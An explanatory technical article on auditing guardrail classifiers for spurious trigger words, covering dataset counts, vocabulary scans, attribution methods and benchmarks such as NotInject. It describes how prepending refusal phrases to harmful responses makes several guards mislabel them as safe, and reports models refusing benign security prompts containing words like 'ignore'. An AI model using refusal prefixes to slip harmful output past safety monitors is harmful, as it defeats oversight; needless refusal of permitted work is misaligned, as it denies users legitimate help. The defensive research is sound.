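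The measures can disagree, as three invented words show. The dataset has 15,000 attacks and 60,000 benign prompts, and k is 1.

| Word | Attacks with it | Benign prompts with it | Log-odds ratio | z of the log-odds ratio | z against the 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 3 | 0 | 2.77 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Moderately common | 30 | 20 | 1.78 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
| Very common | 2,300 | 7,700 | 0.21 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

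The log-odds ratio ranks the rare word first, based on just three prompts. Both z-scores rank the very common word first, although 23% of the prompts containing it are attacks, barely more than the 20% in the whole dataset. The z-score is better for judging whether a difference is real, and the log-odds ratio for estimating how much the word could shift a verdict. Auditors can use both by keeping only the words that pass the z-score test and sorting them by log-odds ratio.

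Small differences in common words are still worth checking. Gardner and colleagues applied their test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The words with the highest scores included "for" and "to". They then gave a trained model single words as input. For each label, the model's average probability for that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the 50 words with the highest scores than on the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

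Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues imagine a person who draws examples from unbiased, balanced data but rejects some of them. If that person rejects a share r of the benign prompts that contain a certain word, the share of attacks among the remaining prompts with that word becomes 1 / (2 − r). Rejecting half of them raises it from 50% to 67%, and it stays there however large the dataset grows. More data only makes the bias easier to detect with the test. For example, far fewer words exceeded the cut-off in a sample of about a quarter of SNLI than in the full dataset.

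### Words too rare to test

The formula for z relies on an approximation that fails for small counts, so rare words need an exact calculation. If a word has no connection with the label and attacks are 20% of the data, the chance that all n prompts containing it are attacks is 0.2ⁿ, and the chance that all are benign is 0.8ⁿ. The first probability falls below one in three million at n = 10, and the second at n = 67.

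The test can therefore miss a word that appears in only one class, such as one found in nine attacks and no benign prompts. In naive Bayes, with one occurrence added to the word's count in each class, that word would add 3.69 to the log-odds of an attack, about as much as a word found in 300 attacks and 30 benign prompts. The test is weakest for words that make a prompt look benign, and misses even one found in 66 benign prompts and no attacks, which would subtract 2.8 from the log-odds.

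A strict cut-off makes sense for a researcher who wants to announce that a dataset is biased. An auditor can use a looser one, because a reviewer needs only a few seconds to dismiss a false suspect. At a one-sided significance level of one in a thousand, the minimum counts fall to 5 and 31, and the test wrongly flags about 30 of 30,000 words in each direction.

Nor does failing the test clear a word, since a classifier can learn a coincidence too.

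### Prompts that share a source

Both z-scores assume that prompts are independent, but pooled prompts are not. Entries to the same contest often share both a template and a label, so the test overstates statistical significance.

Suppose the 50 prompts containing the word, 30 of them attacks, come from five sources, ten from each. Three sources contain only attacks and two contain only benign text. The sample then has only five independent observations, three of them attacks. With n = 5, the same formula gives a z of 2.2, far below the cut-off, instead of 7.1.

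The auditor should repeat the comparison within each source that supplies both labels, using that source's share of attacks as p₀. A word that is split unevenly between the labels in several sources probably reflects how people write attacks, while one that is uneven only in the pooled data probably indicates which source a prompt came from. Both kinds should stay on the list because the classifier trains on the pooled prompts and can learn from either, but they need different repairs.

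### Whether a word should ever reveal the label

Some words that appear more often under one label are relevant to harm. The name of a nerve agent, for example, is part of what makes a request for a recipe dangerous, and a classifier that gave such names no weight would be a worse guardrail. The competency assumption, taken literally, is therefore too strict for guardrails, because it treats every unevenly distributed word as a defect.

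Eisenstein makes the general objection with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" might be more common in positive reviews, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the link with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. Eisenstein then uses a toy grammar to work out when no word would be informative about the label. Among other things, writers would have to use negation in exactly half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones. Real text will practically never meet these conditions, so nearly every word has some correlation with the label. He concludes that an uneven distribution across labels is necessary for a spurious correlation but not sufficient, and that telling spurious correlations from genuine ones takes knowledge of the task.

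*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that have no effect on the label from those that affect it only in combination with others, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. "Ignore" is an example of the second kind, because it affects the label in an instruction to disregard the developer's rules but not in a question about a compiler warning. Deleting the word from the vocabulary would hide part of the attack, so the aim should be to stop the classifier from treating it as sufficient evidence of one.

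Schwartz and Stanovsky add that complete balance is undesirable. Balancing single words leaves phrases unbalanced, and balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves the classifier nothing to learn from. They doubt that any level of balancing in between would remove all the spurious patterns and keep the useful ones. An audit should therefore produce a list of patterns for people to judge, and developers should not expect to empty that list.

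### Having people judge the words

People seem able to tell genuine words from spurious ones fairly consistently. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) had two annotators label the words most strongly tied to sentiment or toxicity. The annotators marked a word as genuine if, all else being equal, they would expect it to be a determining factor in the label, and spurious otherwise. They agreed on about 96% of words, though that figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. Most disagreements involved slang and abbreviations. Attack data are full of jargon, so reviewers of guardrail words should include someone who knows security.

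The question reviewers are asked affects which candidate words they keep. Li and Liu first asked GPT-4o-mini whether each word was especially frequent in malicious prompts, and discarded those that were not. Three people with security expertise then scored the rest from 1 to 5 for how often they appear in attacks, and the 113 words that averaged above 3 were kept. This suited Li and Liu's purpose of writing harmless prompts with attack-like vocabulary. In an audit, it would discard some of the most useful findings, such as a contest's layout mark or an ordinary word that one template repeats. A better question is whether the label would change if the word were replaced and the request stayed the same.

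Existing lists of harmful terms can shorten the work. In hate-speech data, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) set aside words from a hate-speech lexicon as real indicators and looked for artifacts among the rest. The suspected artifacts included punctuation, "@" and "you". Masking them changed the classifier's prediction far more often than masking a random token, which changed it 1.8% of the time. But the suspected artifacts also included "white" and "trash", which together form an insult. Reviewers should see each word in several real prompts from each label so that they notice such phrases.

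For long lists, Wang and Culotta automate part of the judgement. For each word, they search the data for sentences with a similar context but a different word in its place. If the labels usually differ, the word is probably genuine. For example, "It's refreshing to see a movie that" opened a positive review and "it's rare to see a movie that" a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" is genuine. They use these comparisons as features in a second classifier, which sorts words into spurious and genuine. Trained on 200 to 300 labelled words, it reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.82. That is good enough to decide which words people should review first, but too low to replace human review.

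The audit results are worth publishing with the dataset. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) recommend this in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* after studying hate speech on four platforms and finding that different kinds of spurious words needed different treatment. A list of unevenly distributed words would not be enough to choose a fix, so the record should also include each word's counts by label and source and the reviewers' decision on it.

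### Refusals in WildGuardMix and GR-Train

The most complete example of an audit that led to a testable prediction concerns guardrails that check responses. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined two widely used training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, which pair prompts with responses. Both record whether a response refuses the request and whether it is harmful. These are the counts for responses to harmful prompts:

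| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labelled unharmful. If refusal were unrelated to harm, about 4,170 of them would be labelled harmful, since 39% of all responses in the dataset are. In GR-Train, 0.58% of refusals are labelled harmful, compared with 48% of all responses.

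The imbalance probably comes from how developers make such data. They often use safety-trained models to write the unharmful responses, and those models tend to refuse harmful prompts. The harmful responses come from models without that training. A response that only refuses is harmless, but a response can also contain both a refusal and harmful content, and the training data have few or no examples of this.

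Feng and colleagues predicted that guards would pass a harmful response if it contained a refusal. They tested this on 282 harmful responses from WildGuardTest, the test set that accompanies WildGuardMix. They added three refusal phrases, one at a time, to the start of each response. The flip rate is the share of the 282 for which at least one phrase changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals.

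| Guard | Training data | Detected before the change | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

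The flip rates understate the problem, because only a response that the guard had detected can flip. WildGuard-7B had detected 67% of the harmful responses, so it lost more than half of its detections. For the three guards trained on the audited data, refusals flipped far more verdicts than the control sentences did, but for the two Aegis2 guards the rates were nearly the same. The guards trained on the audited data were also vulnerable on Aegis2's test set, so the effect is not limited to WildGuardTest.

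The control rates are good evidence that the guards react to refusals and not just to any added sentence. The evidence that the training data caused this is weaker, because Feng and colleagues compared guards that also differ in their underlying model, size and training method, and some write out their reasoning before the verdict. Size alone seems to matter, because the two GuardReasoner models were trained on the same data and the smaller one flipped more often. But size can't explain the whole pattern, because the 4B Nemotron guard is smaller than WildGuard-7B and flipped much less.

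It is also unclear what protects the Aegis2 guards. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, which contain refusals, offers of other help, explanations of the harm and changes of subject. These make refusals less common among safe responses, but they do not add harmful responses that contain refusals. In naive Bayes, halving the share of safe responses that refuse would lower a refusal's weight by only 0.69. Feng and colleagues did not publish the same table of counts for Aegis2, and they call the difference between the guards "consistent with" their audit. They reduced the flips by disabling parts of the trained models, but isolating the effect of the data would require training the same model twice, with and without harmful responses that contain refusals.

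A count of single words might have missed this pattern. When Feng and colleagues added only a phrase fragment that did not itself express a refusal, WildGuard-7B's verdict never flipped. They found the imbalance because both datasets have a separate label for refusal. Where a dataset records such attributes, or a developer can easily add them, the audit should count them by label, as it does words. Language, file format, length and the presence of a system prompt are obvious candidates.

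## Scanning a trained classifier word by word

An audit of the training data finds words that could mislead a classifier, but it can't show which of them do. Outsiders often can't do an audit at all, because few of the injection classifiers that Li and Liu surveyed came with their training data. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data of newer guardrails as often proprietary too.

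Even complete counts can flag words that barely affect the classifier and miss words that do. A classifier may give an unevenly spread word little weight because another feature already accounts for the same examples. It may also react to a word that appears in none of its training examples, because it starts from a pretrained model that represents related words similarly. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found signs of this in a chat model. They could predict fairly well how far a word would push the model towards refusing from the model's stored representation of that word, before the model had read any prompt. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A learned association doesn't always spread to related words, though. When Chew and colleagues tied "movie" to negative reviews, the model's representation of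 "film" hardly changed.

To scan a trained classifier, the tester inserts one word at a time into harmless text and checks for false alarms. This requires no training data, and most methods work without access to the model's internals.

### One token at a time

The simplest scan is the "token-wise recheck" that Li and Liu used on InjecGuard. (Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, present the same method under a new name.) It has four steps:

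1. Train the classifier in the usual way.
2. Take every entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary.
3. Give each entry to the classifier alone, as if it were a whole prompt.
4. List the entries that the classifier calls attacks.

A single token can't carry out an injection, so Li and Liu count every entry on the list as an error. They regard the classifier's bias towards these tokens as the root cause of over-defence, and they retrained it with harmless sentences written to include those tokens.

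Scanning all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of InjecGuard's base model takes about half an hour at 15 milliseconds each. But many of those tokens are fragments of words, and the scan never tests a whole word if the tokenizer splits it. To include such words, Zhang and colleagues scanned 28,027 common English words that the tokenizer splits, along with 43,544 words that are single tokens.

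Recording each token's score as well as the verdict is also useful. A prompt of one token is unlike almost anything in the training data, and some classifiers flag nearly everything unfamiliar. Meta's PromptGuard flagged 336 of the 339 harmless prompts in NotInject and 73% of Li and Liu's ordinary benign prompts. With such a classifier, the recheck might list much of the vocabulary and reveal little about particular words. Comparing each token's score with the average for all tokens would still show which stand out.

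Li and Liu argue that listing a word by mistake does little harm. If "book" were wrongly listed, the developer would add a correctly labelled sentence about history books to the training data. That might waste a little effort, but it wouldn't teach the classifier anything false. Their argument is reasonable when the list is used only for retraining, but a buyer who uses it to compare two guardrails needs it to be accurate.

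### What single tokens miss

A word may cause a false alarm only when it is part of a phrase or appears alongside other suspicious words. NotInject has 113 harmless prompts each with one, two and three trigger words. Li and Liu tested the first two classifiers below on these prompts. Lek and colleagues tested the other three, which are guardrails for harmful content in general. Each figure is the number of false alarms out of 113 prompts.

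| Classifier | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 27 | 59 | 61 |
| InjecGuard | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

InjecGuard's row shows that its false alarms still doubled between one trigger word and three, even after the recheck and retraining. The last two rows involve so few prompts that chance could explain the rise. Part of the increase may also come from the subject matter, since everyday questions fall from 58 of the one-word prompts to 19 of the three-word prompts, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41.

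Some combinations of words trigger a classifier just because their separate effects add up. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless sentence a log-odds of −4, and each of three words adds 1.5. With one of the words the score is 0.08, with two it is 0.27, and with all three it is 0.62, which is above a threshold of 0.5. A list of the words that are flagged on their own would omit all three, but a list of scores would show that each one raises the log-odds.

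Some words affect the classifier's score only in combination, but testing every pair takes too long. A list of 50,000 words has 1.25 billion pairs, which would take about seven months at 15 milliseconds a pair. Testing only pairs of the 200 highest-scoring words reduces this to 19,900 pairs and five minutes. This shortcut misses pairs in which neither word scores highly alone, so the tester should also include any phrases that an audit found.

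The subject of the prompt can matter as well. *The Autonomy Tax* tests chat models trained with SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection. The test uses harmless technical prompts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". A Llama 3 model refused 1 of 30 prompts on general topics and 14 of 31 on security, while a Mistral model refused 2 of 30 and 20 of 31. These models refuse prompts themselves, without a separate classifier. The test also had no security prompts without trigger words, so the security vocabulary alone might account for some of the refusals. Still, anyone who tried these words only in prompts on general topics would have concluded that they were nearly harmless.

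### Scanning inside carrier prompts

To test each word in context, the tester can add it to several fixed, harmless prompts, called carriers. Zhang and colleagues did this with 71,583 words, but they studied refusals by chat models, not the verdicts of a separate classifier. Their word lists therefore don't apply to guardrail classifiers, though their experience with carriers is still useful.

Counting refusals for that many words would have been slow, since a chat model has to write several answers to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured a change in the model's activations instead. They took 24 words associated with harm, paired each with a neutral word of similar length, and appended both versions to 96 prompts. The average difference in activations, just before the model began its answer, gave them a direction associated with refusal. They then appended every word in the vocabulary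 to 48 benign prompts that the model Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and calculated

shift(w) = average over carriers p of [h(p + w) − h(p)] · μ

h is the list of activations, p + w is the carrier with the word appended, and μ is the direction. A guardrail classifier already produces a score, so a tester can average the change in log-odds instead of using the direction.

Comparing rankings from two halves of a set of carriers shows whether there are enough carriers, but not whether they are the right kind. When Zhang and colleagues split their 48 carriers into random halves, the two rankings correlated at 0.95 and shared 81 of their top 100 words on average. A second scan, on 40 benign prompts that the model almost never refuses, was nearly as repeatable, with a correlation of 0.93 between halves. But the rankings from the two scans correlated at only 0.32, and the word "hack" was at the 99th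 percentile in one and the 49th in the other.

To test which ranking better predicted behaviour, Zhang and colleagues appended 40 of the words to 64 new prompts, half benign and half harmful, that the model refused about half the time. The first ranking correlated with the change in refusals at 0.92 and the second at 0.55. Words such as "proteins", which ranked high only in the second, did not affect refusals. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since they chose 16 of the 40 words because the two rankings disagreed on them. On the other 24, both rankings had correlations of at least 0.91. The test prompts were also more like the first set of carriers, because the model was already prone to refusing both.

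Length may explain part of the disagreement, since one extra word might matter less in a longer prompt. The carriers that the model tended to refuse averaged 19 words, while the others had 90 to 170.

A tester should therefore choose carriers that resemble the harmless prompts the application receives, in both length and subject. If the guardrail protects a tool for programmers, the carriers should include error messages and security questions. It also makes sense to group the carriers by kind and report a ranking for each group, because an average across groups could hide a word that causes trouble in only one of them.

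Each group needs some prompts near the threshold, because a scan that records only verdicts on very safe carriers can miss words that cause false alarms on borderline ones. Suppose a word adds 2 to the log-odds. In a carrier that starts at −6, the score rises from 0.002 to 0.018 and the verdict doesn't change. In one that starts at −1, the score rises from 0.27 to 0.73 and the classifier raises a false alarm.

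The word's position may also matter. Zhang and colleagues' vocabulary scan tested words only at the end of the prompt. In a separate experiment with harmful prompts, inserting an unrelated harm word raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by 37 percentage points when the word was at the start or end, but by 21 points when it was in the middle.

*TokenScanner* (2026) also scans a full vocabulary, but to find trigger words planted in add-ons to image generators. It places each word in several prompt templates and takes the median result, so that one odd template can't put a word at the top. The median also hides a word that matters in only a few contexts, so a guardrail tester could record both the median and the highest few results. *TokenScanner* also shows that related words can score highly together. If "fashion" is the trigger, for example, "fashionable" may score highly too. Grouping such words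 keeps reviewers from treating one problem as several.

Reviewers should read the top-ranked words in the prompts they were added to, because an added word can change what a prompt asks for. Zhang and colleagues appended the ten highest-ranked words from their second scan, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 harmless prompts. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. If a guardrail flags a prompt for the same reason, the flag may not be a false alarm, because the prompt may no longer be clearly harmless.

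A scan of one model doesn't reliably show which words another model reacts to. The word rankings for the seven other chat models in the study had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the ranking for Qwen3.5-4B. Each model's top 1% contained about 716 words, but only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. A developer who retrains a classifier or changes its base model should therefore scan it again.

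### Working back from logged false alarms

Carriers cover only the contexts that the tester thought to include. Real traffic supplies others. Reviewers can read a sample of the prompts that a guardrail flagged, pick out the harmless ones, and use an attribution method to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. There are two basic ways to do this:

gradient score of word i = ‖∂f / ∂xᵢ‖

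deletion score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

In these formulas, f is the log-odds of an attack, x is the prompt and xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i. The gradient score measures how sharply f changes when those numbers change slightly. It takes one forward and one backward pass through the network for the whole prompt, but requires access to the model's internals. The deletion score requires only the classifier's output, but the classifier has to run again for every word. At 15 milliseconds a run, a 300-word prompt takes under five seconds.

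Lek and colleagues mask each token instead of deleting it, and consider this a more direct measure than attention. Both deletion and masking can miss a word when another word in the prompt has the same effect. If either "ignore" or "disregard" is enough to trigger the alarm, removing one from a prompt that contains both changes the score little. The LIME method reduces this problem by removing many random subsets of words and fitting a linear model to the resulting scores.

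Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution methods on shortcuts that they had planted themselves. They added made-up tokens to sentiment and toxicity data so that the tokens determined the label in the new examples. The trained models scored almost 100% on test prompts containing the tokens, while models trained without them scored 50%, so the tokens were clearly what mattered. The researchers then checked how many of the planted tokens each method put at the top of its ranking. These are the results for BERT, a pretrained text model related to the DeBERTa models used in guardrails, as ranges over three datasets:

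| Method | One token | A token that counts only with another | Two tokens in a set order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants of each prompt | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

Integrated gradients average the gradient over steps between a blank input and the real one. The table gives this method's best overall setting for BERT; some other settings did much worse. LIME was almost perfect on single tokens but less reliable on pairs. On average, it did worse when it erased words than when it masked them.

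The length of the gradient was clearly the best choice for BERT, but it found only about half of the paired tokens in an LSTM, an older type of network. Bastings and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a method that works in one setting will work in another. Their procedure can be used to test methods on a guardrail by training a copy with a planted token and checking which method finds it. However, an invented token that always determines the label is easy to find, and a method that finds it might still miss a natural token that is more weakly tied to the label.

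The tester usually doesn't know what the shortcut looks like. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested post hoc explanation methods on image classifiers in this situation. The methods were ineffective when the user did not know which artifact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution also sometimes highlighted an artifact that the model didn't use. Unknown artifacts may be easier to find in text, since words are easier to see than blur, but the false highlights are a good reason to treat highlighted words only as candidates.

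Candidate words from many false alarms are more useful than those from one. A word that is among the top three in 40 of 200 false alarms but occurs in 1% of harmless traffic is worth testing. If it occurs in 20% of harmless traffic, its presence in 40 of 200 false alarms is no more than expected from its frequency.

### Why an attention map is weak evidence

Li and Liu illustrated over-defence with a map showing ProtectAI's attention concentrated on "ignore". An attention weight measures how much information one position takes from another in a particular layer, but it doesn't show whether that information raises the final score, lowers it or has no effect.

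Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed attention weights in trained text classifiers and observed the effect on the output. Changing high weights sometimes had a large effect, but in many cases gradients predicted the effects better.

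*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who argued that the earlier results didn't rule out attention as an explanation and proposed tests for when it could serve as one. But one of their tests also found alternative attention weights, which suggests that attention doesn't always faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. Most of this debate concerned simple LSTM classifiers, which are much smaller than today's guardrails.

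Newer evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, though it covers only one model. Just before answering, Qwen3.5-4B's attention to a harm-related word was no higher than to its neutral counterpart, even though the harm-related word made refusal more likely. Their attention measures had correlations of at most 0.13 with the change in refusals, compared with 0.65 for the shift along their refusal direction. Most of that shift came from parts of the network that process each position separately, after the model had read the word, so an attention map would have missed it.

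For ProtectAI's verdict on "ignore", then, the map supplies a suspect. Replacing the word and running the classifier again would provide much better evidence.

### Chance findings and the second round

A scan of a whole vocabulary produces some suspects by luck alone. Suppose a tester tries 50,000 words in 20 independent harmless prompts each, and none of the words has any effect. The classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1% throughout. The probability that a given word gets three or more false alarms is

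1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.001

About 50 of the 50,000 words will therefore reach three false alarms. Each will appear to have a false-alarm rate of at least 15%, although its true rate is 1%. Requiring four false alarms leaves about two such words but also discards more real trigger words.

Now suppose the vocabulary also contains 40 real trigger words, each with a false-alarm rate of 30%. About 39 of them will get three or more false alarms. The list will have roughly 89 words, more than half of them there by chance. The first-round results don't reliably separate the two groups.

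Retesting the candidates on new prompts filters out those that arose by chance. Rerunning the same prompts would not help, because a classifier normally gives the same score to the same text. With 100 new prompts per word, a chance candidate should cause about one false alarm and a real trigger word about 30, so requiring at least ten would separate them almost perfectly. The second round takes 8,900 runs, or about two minutes, compared with a million runs and four hours for the first.

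Only the second-round results should be used to estimate a word's false-alarm rate. The first-round figures are too high on average for the words that made the list, because many of them made it by having an unusually high count.

The calculation assumes that each word is tested on its own independent sample of prompts. Using the same carriers for every word is more convenient, but then one poorly chosen carrier affects the whole scan. If three of 20 carriers were so close to the threshold that any added word caused a false alarm, all 50,000 words would get at least three false alarms. The tester can detect this before the scan by running the carriers alone and with a few dozen neutral words. The fresh prompts in the second round should also come from different sources, so that they don't share the first set's quirks.

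A word that passes the retest reliably accompanies false alarms, but adding any word of similar length and grammatical type might have the same effect. Li and colleagues therefore compared each trigger word with a control word of this kind in the same prompt.

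## Confirming that a suspected word changes the verdict

The comparison with a control word needs three versions of each harmless prompt, as Li and colleagues describe it:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | Which valve do I need for this radiator? |
| Suspect word | Which bypass valve do I need for this radiator? |
| Control word | Which mixer valve do I need for this radiator? |

If x is the prompt, t the suspect word and r the control word, a true trigger word should produce

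P(flag | x + t) ≫ P(flag | x) ≈ P(flag | x + r)

If the control word raises the rate just as much, the classifier is probably reacting to the extra word or the altered sentence rather than to "bypass". A control word can also be a trigger word, so it is safer to use several and spread them across the prompts.

When a prompt already contains the suspect word, as most prompts from a log of false alarms do, the tester needs a version without it. Deleting "ignore" from "Can I ignore this warning in my code?" leaves a broken sentence, and the classifier might react to that. Replacing "ignore" with "leave" keeps the question intact. As a control, the tester can replace a different word instead, such as "warning" with "message".

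People then have to check that every version is harmless, ideally without seeing the classifier's verdicts. Shire and Kim (2026) did this in *PIDS-Bench* for a sample of 200 security-related prompts from their test set for injection detectors. Two independent annotators agreed on whether a prompt was benign for 199 of the 200, but on whether it was close to a security topic for only 75.5%. Testers should therefore ask simply whether each version is benign. If any version of a prompt fails the check, the tester should drop them all to keep the comparison fair.

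The design also works for features other than words. Lek and colleagues attached each of 250 safe responses to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asked guardrails to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 6.0 for LLaDA-Guard, their own model. The share barely changed for Google's ShieldGemma and Nvidia's NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging responses.

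### Counting the verdicts that change

Suppose a tester has 200 harmless prompts. The classifier flags 12 of them as they stand and 32 after the tester adds the suspect word. These invented results break down as follows:

| | Flagged with the word | Passed with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged without the word | 8 | 4 |
| Passed without the word | 24 | 164 |

Only the 28 prompts whose verdict changed carry information about the word's effect. If the word did nothing, a change would be equally likely in either direction. McNemar's test measures how far the changes depart from an even split:

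χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) = 14.3

Here b is the number of verdicts that changed to "attack" and c is the number that changed back to benign. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in 20, and a value of 14.3 or more about one time in 6,000. A tester with 50 suspect words should raise the cut-off to about 10.8, which this word's 14.3 still exceeds. When only a handful of verdicts change, an exact calculation that treats each change as a coin toss is better.

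With the control word, five verdicts change to "attack" and four change back, so the statistic is 0.11. One significant result and one insignificant result don't prove that the two words differ, so the tester should compare the two altered versions directly. If the classifier flags 23 prompts only with the suspect word and four only with the control word, the statistic is 19² / 27, or 13.4, and the difference between the words is statistically significant.

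The size of the effect matters as well. The suspect word raised the false-alarm rate by 20 / 200, or 10 percentage points. The standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √26 / 200 = 2.5 points

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15 points. If the word occurs in 1% of harmless traffic and has the same effect there, it adds about 0.1 points to the overall false-alarm rate. A weaker trigger word in a tenth of all prompts could do more damage.

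### NotInject

Testers who don't want to write their own prompts can start with NotInject. Li and Liu used GPT-4o-mini to write its 339 prompts, a third each with one, two and three trigger words. The same model screened the prompts for injections, and people reviewed them all. The set includes 84 multilingual prompts, in languages including Chinese and Russian, so some false alarms may be due more to the language than to the trigger words.

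These are some of the scores that Li and Liu published in 2024. All are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Guardrail | NotInject | Ordinary benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, first version | 0.88 | 26.82 | 97.10 |
| Deepset | 5.31 | 34.06 | 91.50 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.64 | 86.20 | 48.60 |
| InjecGuard | 87.32 | 85.74 | 77.39 |
| Lakera Guard | 87.61 | 90.89 | 53.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.71 | 95.18 | 28.28 |

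The scores are now mainly of historical interest, and Meta has since released PromptGuard 2. A NotInject score is informative only alongside a detection rate, because the set contains no attacks and a classifier that never flags anything scores 100%. Llama Guard 3 came close to that score but caught barely a quarter of the attacks in separate tests. For the same reason, Li and Liu's description of ProtectAI's 56.64% as close to random guessing means little.

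GPT-4o-mini wrote each NotInject sentence around its trigger words, so there is no matching version without them. A false alarm on one of these sentences therefore doesn't show that the trigger words caused it.

The set is better suited to comparing two versions of the same guardrail. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adding one detector to a system raised its false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13. The new detector treated too many words as synonyms, so it flagged harmless requests that paired a verb like "show" with a noun like "instructions". Testing either word alone could miss this combination.

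Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may underestimate over-defence in specialised fields. Shire and Kim examined one such field using 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects. They chose 872 from public collections by topic and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 21.6% of the full set and PromptGuard 2 flagged 15.2%. A simple list of suspicious phrases and patterns flagged 22.9%, though it caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test. Harmless writing about security evidently often uses words that people associate with attacks.

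They also presented each of 333 of the harmless prompts in three new ways: inside JSON, surrounded by other text, and after a prefix resembling a system prompt. ProtectAI v2 flagged 45.3% of these versions and PromptGuard 2 flagged 33.2%. The layout probably accounts for much of the increase, but a matched comparison would need the rates for the same 333 prompts in their original form, which Shire and Kim did not publish.

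### Li and colleagues' test of trigger words

Li and colleagues report that inserting one trigger word raised false refusals by 40 to 50%, while matched control words did not. Their published figures support a weaker claim. The paper gives no results for the control words, and the reported increase comes from comparing two different sets of prompts. One set is a mixture of nearly 4,000 ordinary benign prompts, and the other is the part of NotInject with three trigger words in each prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single word.

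A second experiment is more useful. Li and colleagues deleted the trigger words from the same 113 NotInject prompts and ran the guardrails again. This makes it possible to split the headline increase into a part that disappears with the words and a part that remains. The first three columns are false-alarm rates in percent, and the last two are differences in percentage points:

| Guardrail | Ordinary prompts | Trigger prompts | Trigger words deleted | Disappears with the words | Remains |
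|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 | 30.1 | 10.0 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 | 10.8 | 38.6 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 9.8 | −5.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 | 8.0 | 13.4 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 0.9 | 20.8 |

Deleting the words cut ProtectAI v2's false alarms from 61 to 27, which accounts for three quarters of the increase. Li and colleagues don't say how many verdicts changed in each direction, but even the least favourable split these totals allow gives a McNemar statistic of 13. The evidence against PromptGuard 2 is also good, although its reported increase was only 4.1 points. Its false alarms fell from 13 to 2 when the words were deleted, a larger proportional fall than ProtectAI v2's.

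Lakera Guard had the largest increase in false alarms, but most of that increase remained after the words were removed. Something else about the NotInject prompts, perhaps their subject or language, must have caused it. Deepset's false alarms fell only from 99 prompts to 98. It flags about two thirds of ordinary benign prompts anyway, so a list of trigger words would do little to fix it.

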